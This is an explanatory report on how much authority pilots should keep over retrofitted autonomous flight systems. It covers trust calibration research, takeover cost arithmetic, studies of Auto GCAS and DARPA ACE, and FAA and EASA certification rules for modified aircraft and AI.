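The best reason to let the pilot always prevail is that a computer can act forcefully on false data. In October 2008, a faulty data unit on a Qantas A330 sent the flight control computers false angle-of-attack readings. The computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. MCAS also pushed the nose down in response to false readings, with worse results. A pilot can also see things the aircraft has no sensor for, such as the truck on the runway.

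The law supports the same conclusion, because it gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for the flight. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current that only a person or an organisation of people can be held accountable. It would be unfair to hold a pilot accountable for a descent they tried to stop but could not.

The argument for a system that can block dangerous inputs is that pilots also fail, sometimes without knowing it. An unconscious F-16 pilot cannot pull out of a dive, and a disoriented pilot may confidently pull the wrong way. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately set an airliner's target altitude to 100 feet over the Alps. The autopilot flew the descent as commanded, and all 150 people on board died. Dietrich also argues that automating every task needed for a function is generally safer, because it reduces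 or removes errors in the interaction between pilot and machine.

In normal operation, Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft do not let the pilot exceed set limits on bank, load and angle of attack, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls become heavier near the limits, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed them. This makes the Boeing design safer when the system applies a limit in error, but less safe when a pilot pulls too hard in a panic.

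Auto GCAS and Autoland take control on their own when the pilot seems unable to act, and both give it back when the pilot deliberately presses a switch. This protects an unconscious pilot and leaves an alert one in charge. It offers little protection if the pilot is confused enough to press the switch, and none if the pilot wants to crash. Making the switch harder to use would help in those cases, but it would also make it harder for an alert pilot to take over from a system that had failed.

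The pilot of a Caravan with a retrofitted system should normally be able to override it with one press of a button, whichever way the aircraft is heading. The system is likely to be wrong and the pilot right much more often than a pilot deliberately crashes, especially while the technology is new. The system could reasonably resist a pilot's input for a moment if independent sensors agreed that the input would soon cause a crash and no other explanation was likely. A pull away from the runway would meet that test only if the aircraft was close to a stall. Even then, the system should limit how far the nose rises and let the pilot abandon the landing.

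## Trust calibration: when pilots intervene

A pilot who can stop a retrofit system with one button press still has to decide when to do it. Switching off a system that is landing well gains nothing and may jolt the aircraft close to the ground, but waiting for a faulty system to correct itself may use up the height the pilot needs to recover.

### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley gave these two mistakes their usual names. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They also described abuse, in which designers automate functions without regard for the people involved, and the operator's job becomes a by-product. They warn that abuse can promote the other two. Bainbridge made a similar complaint about automation.

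The Asiana crew's reliance on the autothrottle at San Francisco was misuse. The crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen may have been a case of disuse. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, presents it as an example of reluctance to use automation. Disuse is harder to establish than misuse, since a crew may leave automation off because they are busy or disoriented rather than distrustful.

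In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so it does not always match trust. A pilot may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or rely on a system they distrust because they are too busy to fly by hand.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how far trust changes when the system's ability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole.

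A pilot's trust in an added system needs to match its reliability in each condition, not just on average. Suppose the system completes 999 of every 1,000 landings in calm air but only 950 in strong crosswinds. A pilot who flies equally often in both and always expects about 975 is right on average, but will be too relaxed in crosswinds and too nervous in calm air.

Pilots can distrust one autonomous system without losing trust in others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several drones, one of them unreliable. The researchers found no evidence that the unreliable drone reduced the pilots' trust in the others, though one researcher cautioned that the result needs replication. Separate drones are also easier to tell apart than functions of one system. A pilot who has seen software taxi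 a Caravan badly may not know whether the same software handles the landing.

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. For example, a safety pilot who knows only that the last 200 landings went well has no other reason to trust the system when the next one looks odd.

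### When a takeover is worth its cost

A simple rule shows how ready a pilot should be to intervene. Let *p* be the chance that the system is failing, given everything the pilot can see. Let C_f be the harm from a needless takeover and C_m the harm from missing a real failure. Assume for now that taking over from a failing system always works, and that neither correct choice causes harm.

If the pilot takes over, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f, because the takeover is needless whenever the system was working. If the pilot leaves the system on, the expected cost is *p* × C_m. Taking over is better when

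*p* × C_m > (1 − *p*) × C_f

which rearranges to

*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The costs below are illustrative, and only their ratio matters.

| Situation | Cost of a needless takeover | Cost of a missed failure | Take over when the chance of failure exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1 | 9 | 10 percent |
| Landing, at 300 feet | 5 | 995 | 0.5 percent |
| Landing, at 20 feet | 100 | 900 | 10 percent |

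In cruise, a missed failure is relatively low-risk because the pilot has time to notice it later. At 300 feet, a missed failure could be fatal, while a needless takeover leads only to a go-around, so a small doubt is enough to justify taking over. At 20 feet, grabbing the controls can itself cause a hard landing, so the pilot again needs stronger evidence.

Suppose the system fails on one landing in 10,000, and the nose dips unexpectedly on 90 percent of failing landings and 1 percent of good ones. In a million landings, the nose dips on 90 of the 100 failing landings and on 9,999 good ones. A pilot who sees the nose dip therefore faces a 0.9 percent chance of failure.

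At 300 feet, the pilot should take over, even though about 111 of every 112 such takeovers will be needless. In cruise, given the same evidence and the same odds, the pilot should leave the system on and keep watching. Needless takeovers near the ground are therefore weak evidence that a pilot distrusts the system too much.

By the same arithmetic, an alarm triggered by the dip would produce about 111 false alarms for every real one, and pilots might learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley observe that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers do not consider how rare the real condition is.

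The rule also depends on the pilot. If a takeover from a failing system succeeds with probability *s*, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + *s* × C_m). With *s* at one half, the threshold at 300 feet rises from 0.5 percent to about 1 percent, and the dip no longer justifies a takeover. By this reasoning, a pilot who is out of practice or slow to reach the controls should intervene less often, which is a better argument for keeping the pilot ready than for leaving the system alone.

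*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) uses a related test from Okamura and Yamada. Under this test, someone overtrusts a system if they think it is better than they are at a task when it is worse, and undertrusts it in the opposite case. If the system succeeds 95 percent of the time and the pilot 90 percent, a pilot who puts the system at 99 percent overestimates it but is still right to use it. Lee and See would call this overtrust, although it does no harm here. The test is useful for deciding who should do a whole task, but it treats a needless takeover and a missed failure as equally serious, which they rarely are on an approach.

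No pilot will calculate these odds at 300 feet, so the rule is more useful beforehand, when an airline decides which signs should trigger a go-around, and afterwards, when someone judges whether a takeover was reasonable. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often the best choice in cruise.

### How readiness changes during a flight

The closest published evidence from a retrofit system comes from Ribbit, a Toronto company that fitted its autonomy system to a Quad City Challenger 2, a small two-seat aeroplane. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of taxiing and flying from 2021 to 2023. The system could taxi, take off, cruise and land, and a safety pilot could disengage it and return to ordinary stick-and-rudder control. The tests ran in summer and winter, and in crosswinds up to the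 aircraft's demonstrated maximum.

Three test engineers and two test pilots watched synchronised cockpit video, flight displays and graphs from the flights. They then estimated how much they had trusted the system at each moment, from 0 for none to 1 for absolute trust. They also estimated a threshold, the level of trust they had needed to leave the system on. In the IMPACTS homeostasis model, the human intervenes when the threshold rises above their trust in the system.

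The model fits the cost rule if trust is the pilot's estimate of the chance that the system will cope. The threshold is then C_m / (C_f + C_m). With the illustrative costs above, the threshold is 90 percent in cruise and 99.5 percent at 300 feet on the approach, so a pilot whose trust stays at 95 percent would leave the system on in cruise but take over on the approach.

| Phase | Trust threshold | What the crew did or reported |
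|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | The pilot sometimes taxied by hand because the system accelerated and braked too gently |
| Take-off | Rose during the roll and stayed high in the initial climb | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch |
| En route | Settled at a new level for flight | Trust grew slowly as the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilot |
| Landing | Rose fastest and reached its highest level | The pilot's hand again hovered over the switch, and the threshold fell once the aircraft had left the runway |

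During take-off, the crew were watching the speed, the centreline, the engine, the remaining runway and the radio. The moment after lift-off worried them most, because the software had to switch from its runway rules to its climb rules. Any sudden nose-down movement at that point raised the pilots' stress and reduced their trust in the system, even if the movement was objectively safe. Landing was harder still, because the aircraft moved around more and had to lose energy in a controlled way.

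The takeovers during taxiing show that pilots sometimes intervene for reasons other than distrust. The engineers saw the system performing as designed, but the pilot was impatient. Counting these takeovers as doubts about safety would make the pilot seem much less trusting than he or she was.

Pilots also seem to judge the same movement differently when they are causing it. In some tests, the crew rocked the aircraft at increasing frequencies to measure its stability. The pilots accepted larger and faster movements when flying by hand than when the system was flying, although they knew the system could control the movements more finely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sense of control and the roller-coaster motion explain this.

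Besides the threshold model, Wang and colleagues drew on Lee and See's three reasons for trust and on another model that divides trust into dispositional (what the person brings), situational (what is happening now) and learned (what experience has taught). For example, familiarity with ordinary autopilots probably gave the pilots some learned trust before their first flight with the system, but may also have made them expect more of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models help to interpret behaviour but cannot predict a specific level of trust.

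The trust ratings are weak evidence. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The five people who rated it had conducted the tests and knew how each flight had ended. They based their ratings partly on body language and on the number and timing of disengagements, so the ratings cannot independently explain why a pilot disengaged the system. Five of the paper's seven authors worked for Ribbit. The paper does not report how many disengagements there were or how many were necessary.

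The hand positions are more convincing because a camera recorded them. They also fit the cost rule, since a hand already over the switch makes a takeover more likely to succeed. But it is hard to tell from them whether the pilot's trust was too high or too low.

### What pilots say and what they do

An experiment at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory suggests that asking pilots how much they trust a system is a poor way to predict when they will intervene. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports the experiment, in which 17 Army aviators used a desktop program called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They had to keep a drifting circle on a target, respond to warning lights, answer radio calls and balance fuel between tanks at the same time. The program is not a flight simulator, so the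 participants were not controlling an aircraft and could not crash.

Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation, either on their own initiative or after a prompt. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each trial they filled in another about this automation.

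Aviators who generally trusted automation also reported more trust in this system, but neither trust questionnaire predicted how much they used it. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators turned on the automation unprompted in 59 of 68 trials for the fuel task and 51 of 68 for tracking, compared with 25 for the radio and 24 for the lights. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

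The experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest link between stated trust and use. However, Lee and See describe an earlier result that also casts doubt on questionnaires. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 percent of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 19 percent. An airline that chose safety pilots whose answers were sceptical of automation might get worse monitors.

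The aviators used the 70 percent system about as much as the 90 percent one. This looks like poor resolution, perhaps because five minutes was too short to notice the difference. But it could also have been sensible to use both systems if an overloaded aviator would have scored only 60 percent on a task by hand. Ranes and colleagues found that using automation for an extra 10 percent of the time raised scores by about one point, so the aviators had some reason to rely on it. Using it more did not reduce the workload they reported, possibly because they were still checking on the automation.

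### Letting the pilot choose

In a companion experiment at the same laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested whether pilots should decide when automation takes over a task (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, November 2025). Twenty-four Army aviators completed four ten-minute blocks on the same task battery. The program estimated their workload and determined when automation would help.

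In two blocks, the handoffs were voluntary. A switch changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the other two, the handoffs were forced. The program moved tasks back and forth, and the aviator could not stop it. The researchers also varied the display. One version had only the switches, and the other, which they called transparent, added a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits at which the program would act. Each aviator experienced all four combinations.

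When the program froze and asked questions such as which tasks had been automated, the aviators scored about 84 percent with voluntary handoffs and 64 percent with forced ones. The effect size was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, which roughly means that the type of handoff accounted for 63 percent of the variation left after setting other influences aside. This is the experiment's most useful result for a retrofitted system, because a pilot who has agreed to a change is less likely to be confused about it afterwards.

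The researchers also concluded that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration. Their combined measure of trust, which included questionnaires, use of the automation and eye movements, had an effect size of 0.34. Only one individual measure remained significant after statistical correction, the share of viewing time pilots spent on the automated fuel task, which was about 13 percent with voluntary handoffs and about 26 percent with forced ones. The questionnaires showed no reliable difference.

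Aviators who look less at an automated task may trust it more, but this is not evidence that their trust is better calibrated. The automation in this experiment was set to score about 80 percent on three tasks and 85 percent on tracking throughout, so the experiment could not show whether trust rose and fell with the system's ability. Given how often the automation made mistakes, aviators who looked at it less may have trusted it too much.

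Voluntary handoffs are still a sensible default for an added system. For example, a pilot who had to confirm an approach before the system began it would know that it had begun. Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced handoffs for emergencies, when asking for consent takes too long or the pilot cannot answer.

### How F-16 pilots came to accept Auto GCAS

F-16 pilots offer a rare chance to study trust in a system that takes control of a real aircraft. The system, Auto GCAS, pulls an F-16 away from the ground at the last moment. According to ASASI, it had been in development since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it despite its potential to save their lives. They had good reason to worry about software that could take over the controls at low altitude.

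Air Force researchers interviewed the test pilots and identified three main influences on their trust in the system. It rarely interfered when it was not needed, its recovery resembled what a pilot would have done, and training let the pilots see that it worked. In Lee and See's terms, the first and third are evidence of performance, while the second makes the process easier to understand.

The Air Force then began a four-year study of how ordinary squadron pilots' trust developed, starting with visits to Hill Air Force Base in Utah (Wright-Patterson AFB, *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*). Ho and colleagues (2017) reported the first year's results in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Pilots generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, but kept what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame faults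 on hardware and did not think an activation would damage a pilot's reputation.

The F-16's display shows when an automatic recovery is approaching, and the researchers thought this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot might, for instance, start using it to judge how low to go. The cue makes the system easier to understand, but it could also encourage pilots to misuse the system by relying on automatic recovery as part of a normal manoeuvre.

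These studies mostly measure acceptance, not calibration. They show why pilots leave the system on, but not whether they would recognise a situation in which it could not save them. Trust in an added system may also be harder to build through word of mouth, because the whole squadron hears about it when Auto GCAS saves an unconscious pilot, but pilots don't talk about a Caravan landing normally for the two-hundredth time.

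### Trust during a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme aimed to let software fly the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle, and it needed a way to measure trust while the pilot was busy. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022), a US Air Force briefing, describes one approach, in which the pilot gets a second task and an eye tracker in the helmet measures how the pilot divides attention between that task and the dogfight. A pilot who keeps looking up to check the software presumably trusts it less.

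Nine pilots tried a similar arrangement in real flight, each flying nine scenarios in which an autonomous agent fought another aircraft while the pilot worked on a mission-management task. Researchers recorded how often the pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they checked on it, and how hard they were working. These measures agreed reasonably well with the pilots' own reports of trust, but the researchers had not yet worked out which levels of trust were appropriate, too high, or too low.

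SoarTech, a company that worked on ACE, faced the same gap. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that its team measured and modelled pilots' trust, and that the next step was to compare this trust with what the dogfighting software could do. Without that comparison, a researcher who sees a pilot look away for ten seconds can't tell whether it was a mistake.

SoarTech also tried to influence trust through the pilot's display. In virtual reality, pilots saw the software's assessment of whether it was winning, an estimated chance of victory in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of hard turns to come. Taylor reports that pilots found the assessment useful, although some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of victory was hard to calculate and useful only if reliable. The assessment also changed several times a second, so the designers had to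 slow the display to a speed people could follow.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested an aid that helps pilots divide their attention. ACE partly funded the work. Pilots experienced real combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to be in control, but the agent's control was simulated. With the aid switched on, the pilots' performance and trust rose and their workload fell. The result is encouraging, but higher trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before.

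### How much the display should explain

Many researchers expect pilots to calibrate their trust better when they can see what a system is doing and why. The best evidence comes from McGuirl and Sarter (2006), who tested 30 instructor pilots in a motion simulator with an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw the aid's confidence level at each moment. Pilots who saw the confidence level stalled less often, judged the aid's accuracy better and were more willing to reverse a decision that was not working.

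The Army experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload, with an effect size of 0.35 on a combined measure, and recommended hiding most explanations during demanding phases of flight. They also found that the display did not reliably change trust. If the workload result is right, an added system should give its pilot fairly little information.

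The published averages, however, do not clearly support the workload finding. The aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with either display. The combined measure also included their task scores, on the assumption that lower scores meant higher workload. Yet two of the scores that differed most between the displays were better with the transparent one.

| Measure | Switches only | Transparent display |
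|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61 | 61 |
| Multitasking efficiency, out of 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Responding to warning lights, out of 100 | 65 | 67 |
| Understanding what was happening, out of 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what would happen next, out of 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |

The transparent display did worse only on understanding. Either some of the published averages are wrong, or the direction of the effect is reversed in the combined measure. Until the researchers resolve this, the experiment is weak evidence for keeping information from pilots.

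The two studies also tested different kinds of information. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots saw how likely the aid was to be right, which bears directly on whether to follow it. The Army panel showed the program's estimate of the aviator's workload and when the program would act, so an aviator could read the panel and still not know whether the automation was about to make a mistake.

Explaining how a system works can also make people intervene more without doing better. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), 60 university students and staff played a two-dimensional search game with a computer-controlled aircraft. One group read a six-page description of the aircraft's software, another practised with it, and a third got little introduction. The group that read the description overrode the aircraft more and used its automatic mode less than the others, but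 all three groups had similar average scores. The result is only suggestive, because the participants were not pilots and losing the game had no real consequences, but it favours practice with an added system over a longer manual.

The most useful information is probably whatever would change the pilot's decision. On a crosswind approach, this might be how close the wind is to the system's limit, or a warning that two of its sensors disagree. It should appear only when the margin is shrinking. Okamura and Yamada's work supports this. As Taylor summarises it, cues improved calibration, and designers should show them only when trust clearly needs correcting. Some of these cues should lower the pilot's trust, and a company may be reluctant to build that into its own product.

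### Measuring calibration in an added system

Developers of self-driving cars often report the distance travelled per disengagement, and Javorsek proposes hours per disengagement as the equivalent for military aircraft. The figure is easy to collect, but it depends on both the system's reliability and the pilot's willingness to intervene. It would rise if the software improved or if pilots stopped paying attention.

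Suppose two pilots each monitor 400 simulated approaches, 40 of which contain a fault that requires a takeover. Both take over 40 times.

| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers on faulty approaches | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Takeovers on good approaches | 4 of 360 | 36 of 360 |
| Total cost, using the values for 300 feet | 4,000 | 36,000 |

Pilots A and B disengage the system at the same rate, but Pilot B's mistakes do nine times as much harm. A useful measure therefore has to separate necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones and count the failures the pilot missed. It should do so for each phase of flight, because the right threshold for intervening differs between cruise and approach.

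In a simulator, researchers know which approaches are faulty because they create the faults, but a fault on every tenth approach keeps pilots unusually alert. A better test would give each pilot dozens of uneventful flights and then one fault without warning. It would need many pilots, because each would face only one fault, but it would be much more like a safety pilot's job.

Researchers could also change the system's reliability and see whether pilots adjust. If the system becomes worse in crosswinds, well-calibrated pilots should take over more often in crosswinds but not in calm air. Each Army experiment lacked either a change in reliability or a realistic flying task, so neither could test this properly.

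When a pilot takes over on a real flight, nobody knows for certain what would have happened otherwise. Engineers can estimate it by putting the recorded wind, speed and position into a simulator and letting the system continue. They should also replay approaches on which the pilot did not take over but the aircraft came close to a limit, since these may include failures that ended well by luck. Someone other than the manufacturer should check the results, because the simulation will share many of the manufacturer's assumptions about the system.

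Pilots could also estimate, before each approach, how likely the system is to land without help. If they say 95 percent on 200 approaches and are well calibrated, the system will need help on about ten. This method works less well for very reliable systems. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.5 percent takes about 600 landings without a failure, so a small test programme can check calibration only in conditions where the system fails often.

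Eye tracking, hand positions and response times would help explain the results, but they cannot replace a record of which takeovers were necessary. Ribbit and Merlin already film their cockpits and record flight data, so they have much of the data they need. But Merlin does not appear to have published whether its system would have landed safely on the two crosswind approaches in Alaska where its safety pilots took over.

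## What approval requires of the pilot's controls and displays

A company must convince a regulator that the modified aircraft, including the pilot's means of controlling it, is safe before it can sell an added system for ordinary service. In the United States, a company that modifies another manufacturer's design does this by applying for a supplemental type certificate, which approves both the modification and its effect on the original design, according to the FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates*.

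The applicant and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, the list of rules the modified aircraft has to meet. They then agree on the means of compliance, the tests and analyses that will show it meets them. A certification plan combines these with a list of the documents the applicant will deliver.

The tests agreed for showing compliance matter as much as the wording of the rule. Suppose a rule requires that the pilot can disengage the autopilot quickly. The company might show compliance with a wiring analysis, a bench test of the switch, and flights on which test pilots press it during a simulated servo fault. If those pilots all know a fault is coming, the company can complete the plan without learning how a surprised pilot would respond.

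### Reliable's record

Reliable's project uses the FAA's issue papers, which track how the agency and an applicant resolve difficult technical or regulatory questions.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before mid-2019 | Reliable submitted a draft certification plan |
| August 2022 | The FAA accepted the certification basis |
| June 2023 | The FAA accepted the certification plan |
| February 2024 | Reliable announced that the FAA had accepted its means of compliance |
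| April 2026 | Reliable said the issue papers were closed and it was delivering compliance material |
| October 2026 | The chief executive forecast certification in 18 to 24 months |

Reliable Robotics says the 2022 agreement covers its first product, the continuous autopilot with a pilot on board. In Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*, chief executive Robert Rose says the pilot will program the aircraft but won't touch the flight controls. Presumably he means normal flights, since a pilot who handles abnormal procedures may have to fly by hand.

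*Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's October forecast of approval in 18 to 24 months, which would be between April and October 2028. This fits the 2028 target that *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System* (Alcock, 2026) reported in April. The company has missed the same forecast before. Rose acknowledged in 2023 that the date was hard to predict because the FAA still had to review all the test evidence.

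The length of the project may also affect which rules apply. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, an application for a change to a small aircraft lasts three years. An applicant who needs longer can reapply or extend the application, but either way gets a later application date and may have to meet newer rules. A certificate issued in April 2028 would need an application dated April 2025 or later, at least two and a half years after the FAA accepted Reliable's certification basis. Reliable does not appear to have said publicly whether it has updated that basis.

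The federal programme at Albuquerque lets Reliable fly cargo before certification. The safety pilots on those flights may therefore rely on controls and displays that the FAA has not finished reviewing.

### Parts the company does not change

An applicant has to show that the modification and every "affected area" meet the rules. An area can be affected even if the modification doesn't physically change it. The FAA's guidance on modified aircraft, *AC 21.101-1B* (2016), gives the example of adding a fuel tank and a fuel conditioning unit. The original tanks stay the same, but they become affected areas because fuel now moves through the system differently.

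On a Caravan with servos on its cables, the original elevator cable would probably be an affected area, because it now carries loads from a motor as well as from the pilot. The column, the trim, the old autopilot and the aircraft's handling could also be affected areas. The applicant can keep an area under its existing rules only by showing the FAA that the change does not affect it.

The FAA also determines whether the change is "significant". If it is, the affected areas generally have to meet the newest rules. If not, the applicant can use older rules, possibly as old as those in the aircraft's original type certificate. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

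The 2016 guidance lists an autopilot installation on a small aeroplane as not significant. On transport aeroplanes, it lists three relevant changes as significant: reducing the flight crew as part of a flight deck update, giving the crew a new way to enter commands that was not considered in the original certification, and changing the main flight controls to fly-by-wire. A touchscreen usually leaves the assumptions behind the original certification valid, but voice control probably does not.

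An autopilot that also taxis, brakes and takes off fits the small-aeroplane example poorly, because the Caravan was certified on the assumption that a pilot would do those things. That assumption still partly holds with a pilot on board, which may be one reason companies seek approval for this stage first. Neither Reliable nor the FAA appears to have published how the agency classified the change.

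The FAA has to check that the certification basis is adequate for the new design, so older rules do not necessarily leave a gap. If the basis is inadequate, the agency can apply a later rule or write special conditions, as it is doing for Skyryse's helicopter.

Earlier modifications also affect what approval requires. The FAA slide deck *Application of § 21.101 Designation of Applicable Regulations* describes a helicopter approved only for flight in visual conditions. Three companies separately add displays, radios and an autopilot without changing that limit. A fourth company, which applies to combine the modifications and remove the limit, must account for their cumulative effect. Caravans also vary, so an added system that works safely with one older autopilot may need a new assessment with another.

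### Which rules bind which aircraft

The rules on override and human error differ considerably between the aircraft that companies are modifying.

| Aircraft | Rules | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan, under rules from before August 2017 | Part 23, including 23.1329 | The pilot can quickly disengage the autopilot or overpower it |
| Caravan, under current rules | Part 23, including 23.2600 | The crew can monitor the systems and do their tasks, and the design minimises crew errors that could create further hazards |
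| Robinson R66 helicopter | Part 27, plus special conditions | The pilot can disengage and overpower the autopilot, and the proposed conditions add warnings near the limits of control |
| Large transport aeroplanes | Part 25, including 25.1329 and 25.1302 | The autopilot disengages quickly without a dangerous jolt, and the crew can understand the equipment, intervene and manage foreseeable errors |
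| C-130J in military service | Military airworthiness criteria | The responsible military authority assesses the design and accepts any remaining risk |

The most important difference between Part 25 and Part 23 concerns mode confusion. Rule 25.1302 requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the crew's tasks, while Part 23 only sets the broader goal of minimising errors. That goal would allow the FAA to ask a company modifying a Caravan for the same clarity, but the details depend on the means of compliance, which Reliable has not published in full.

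The requirement in 25.1302 to help crews manage errors excludes errors of skill in flying by hand. A pilot who takes over correctly but then lands badly through lack of practice would fall largely outside it. Training rules and the airline's own procedures would have to cover that risk.

Military approval can come earlier and for a different use. DroneXL (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense has deemed Reliable's fully uncrewed system airworthy for military operations, which led to a $17.4 million Air Force contract. This is good evidence that the system can fly, but weak evidence about cockpit controls because nobody is on board to use them. Merlin's C-130J will carry a crew, so its military reviewers have to consider how that crew would intervene.

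### How much a safety assessment can rely on the pilot

A safety assessment lists what could fail, how serious each failure would be and how often it could happen. The more serious the result, the rarer the failure has to be. For transport aeroplanes, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In older FAA guidance for small aeroplanes of the Caravan's weight, the limit is about once in 100 million flight hours.

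In its safety analysis, a company can count on the pilot to notice a failure and correct it. Guidance for transport aeroplanes allows this if the pilot can recognise the failure and responding to it does not create an excessive workload. The company may then assume that the pilot always succeeds, because the guidance treats the probability of human error as too difficult to calculate.

That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a servo fault pushes a Caravan's nose down near the ground once every 100,000 flight hours, and that the aircraft crashes unless the pilot corrects it.

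| Share of faults the pilot fails to correct | Crashes from this fault | Compared with the target of one in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Meets it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | Just meets it |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 10 times too many |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million hours | 100 times too many |

A developer would need about 3,000 surprise trials without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that pilots miss no more than one fault in 1,000. No developer of an added system is likely to run that many, which is another reason to rely on redundancy near the ground.

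Boeing relied too heavily on pilots' responses when it assessed the safety of the 737 MAX. It classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to counter the activation. That classification made it easier to justify a design that depended on a single sensor.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

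In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires makers of transport aeroplanes to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that change the flight path without a command from the crew. It also required the FAA to develop rules for safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made the criteria for safety assessments more consistent across a transport aeroplane's systems, including its flight controls, partly to reduce the risks of new flight control technology. These reforms do not apply to the Caravan, although the same mistake about a pilot's response could happen there.

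Changes to the rules for modified aircraft would have a wider effect. The act led the FAA to set up a committee of manufacturers, modifiers and trade associations, with regulators as observers. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2024) recommends that applicants keep reassessing the affected areas as a design develops, and review them specifically for effects on the flight deck, human factors and safety-critical information. This would suit a retrofit, because adding a tablet can change the meaning of an existing switch.

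The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) recommends that the FAA define "affected area" and "assumptions used for certification" more clearly. It also rewrites an earlier definition that a group of international regulators had criticised as complex and likely to reduce the number of changes classed as significant. Their concern is reasonable because that classification has major consequences. The proposals are advisory, and the FAA has not yet adopted them.

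### EASA's levels and machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies artificial intelligence in aircraft by how the human and the machine share authority. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes six levels.

| Level | What the AI does | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the human choose a decision or action | Full |
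| 2A | Carries out tasks under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Works with the human towards a shared goal and can act under supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human when it needs help | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Software that only transcribes the radio would be at Level 1A. If it also suggested a new altitude for the pilot to approve, it would be at 1B. A learned system that flew the whole trip and needed the pilot only for abnormal procedures would look more like 3A, even with a disconnect button on the control wheel.

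In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for turning this work into regulatory material. The proposal sets out how to show that an AI system is trustworthy, including requirements for human factors, but it covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a learned system at Level 3A would need further rules. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation.

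The levels apply only to AI, so an ordinary program could have the same authority over an aircraft without being assigned one. Limiting the levels to AI makes sense for checking training data, but it makes them a poor guide to mode confusion, because a pilot who doesn't know whether the aircraft will level off has the same problem whether engineers wrote the rule or a model learned it.

Developers of conventional aviation software have to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. This is hard with machine learning, because the behaviour comes from training data instead of code written by an engineer. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard to address this, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It extends the engineering process to the data and the training, and requires developers to define the conditions in which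 the model should work. The first edition focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service, so a certified system would not change its behaviour from one flight to the next.

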